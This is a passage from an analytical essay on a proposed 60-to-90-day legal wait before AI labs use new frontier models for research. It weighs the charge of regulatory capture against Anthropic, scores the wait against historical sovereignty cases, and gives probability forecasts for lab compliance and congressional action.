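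Congress has considered many more AI bills than it has passed. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slowdown. The government has shown that it will publicly ask for safety measures, but not yet that it will defend an expensive one against opposition.

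### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape a rule to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of regulation but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. Constantin reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval.

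The argument that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller firms is sound. An outside audit costing $5 million would take 5% of Alder's $100 million computing budget, but only about 0.05% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic supported a rule requiring such audits because the rule would hurt smaller rivals, its support would not be evidence that it was willing to pay for safety.

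Some of Anthropic's conduct makes the suspicion more plausible. A draft bill that it had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might have made a dangerous release harder to stop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the company's support for regulation attracts this suspicion.

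Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason to regulate some small models, but it doesn't answer the complaint about cost. A better answer is that the waiting period would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a business adapting an existing model would not have to wait. The cost of waiting would fall on the few companies building frontier models. The complaint is therefore stronger against audits and paperwork than against the wait. Congress could also exempt small developers, or reimburse them as it did small phone companies that had to remove Huawei equipment.

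Liability alone is a weak substitute for regulation, because a catastrophe could cost more than the responsible company owns. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting regulation "in addition to" existing liability rules, with no protection from lawsuits for companies just because they comply. That is evidence against regulatory capture, since a company seeking favourable treatment would normally want such protection. But Anthropic's leaked draft is a reason to judge the company's position by the bills it supports.

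### Forecasting the 60-to-90-day wait

If the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days stopped all of a developer's progress, it would be equivalent to a k of 1.3 to 1.5. The true k would be lower, because research would continue with the previous model and the developer could still sell the new one. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

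The price is within the range that some governments accepted for sovereignty. Munich accepted a k of about 1.5 for Linux, and China imposed a k of 1.2 to 1.5 on inference. We can also score the wait on the seven conditions we used to compare the sovereignty cases.

| Condition | Score | Reason | Average of paid cases | Average of refused cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 0 | The danger comes from the developer's own model | 0.7 | 0.75 |
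| Substitute | 1 | Researchers can use the previous model | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Compensation | 0 | Developers would bear the cost | 0.2 | 0 |
| Other pays | 1 | Congress would decide and developers would pay | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Rivals bound | ½? | The law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Exemptions | ½? | Developers could still sell the new model | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Checkable | ½ | Inspectors inside a laboratory could check, but outsiders could not | 0.9 | 0.5 |

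The differences between these scores and the averages add up to 2.6 for the paid cases and 2.6 for the refused cases, so the table as a whole does not favour either outcome. However, the score for rivals is doubtful. If Chinese developers are too far behind to threaten American ones during the wait, that score should be 1. The total would then fall to 2.1 for the paid cases and rise to 3.1 for the refused cases, and the table would favour payment.

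Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions now, and wants tighter export controls to help preserve its lead. Amodei's position is easier to defend for a delay of two to five months. If the slowdown lasted years, Chinese developers would clearly count as unbound rivals, and the sovereignty cases would point towards refusal.

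The two conditions with the best support are that rivals are bound too and that a usable substitute exists. They suggest that American developers would accept the wait under an enforced law but not adopt it alone. They are weaker evidence on whether Congress will pass such a law. The percentages below are judgements informed by the cases, because twelve table rows are too few to calculate reliable probabilities.

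| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| Through 2027, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind observes a 60-day wait on two successive frontier models while either of the others does not wait | 90% |
| By the end of 2027, the United States enacts a law that itself requires a wait of at least 60 days | 10% |
| If such a law takes effect with inspectors inside the laboratories, all three companies substantially comply in its first year | 80% |

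The second probability is low because no AI bill had reached the House floor by September and the strongest current proposal has only one Republican backer. That proposal would let a regulator set limits, but it doesn't specify a 60-day wait. The new Congress may be more willing to regulate, but it would still have to overcome objections such as Sacks's. The third probability would be higher if inspectors could easily tell capability research from safety research. Much of the work serves both purposes, so a company could obey the wording of the law while continuing some of the research the law was meant to delay.

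The central forecast would be proved wrong if, before the end of 2027, one of the three companies waited at least 60 days before using each of two successive frontier models for capability research, with no law requiring the wait, while another used its new models for that research immediately. Evaluators inside the company would have to confirm when each model finished training and when researchers first used it to improve a successor. A single long wait would not be enough, because the company might have needed that time to finish testing the model.
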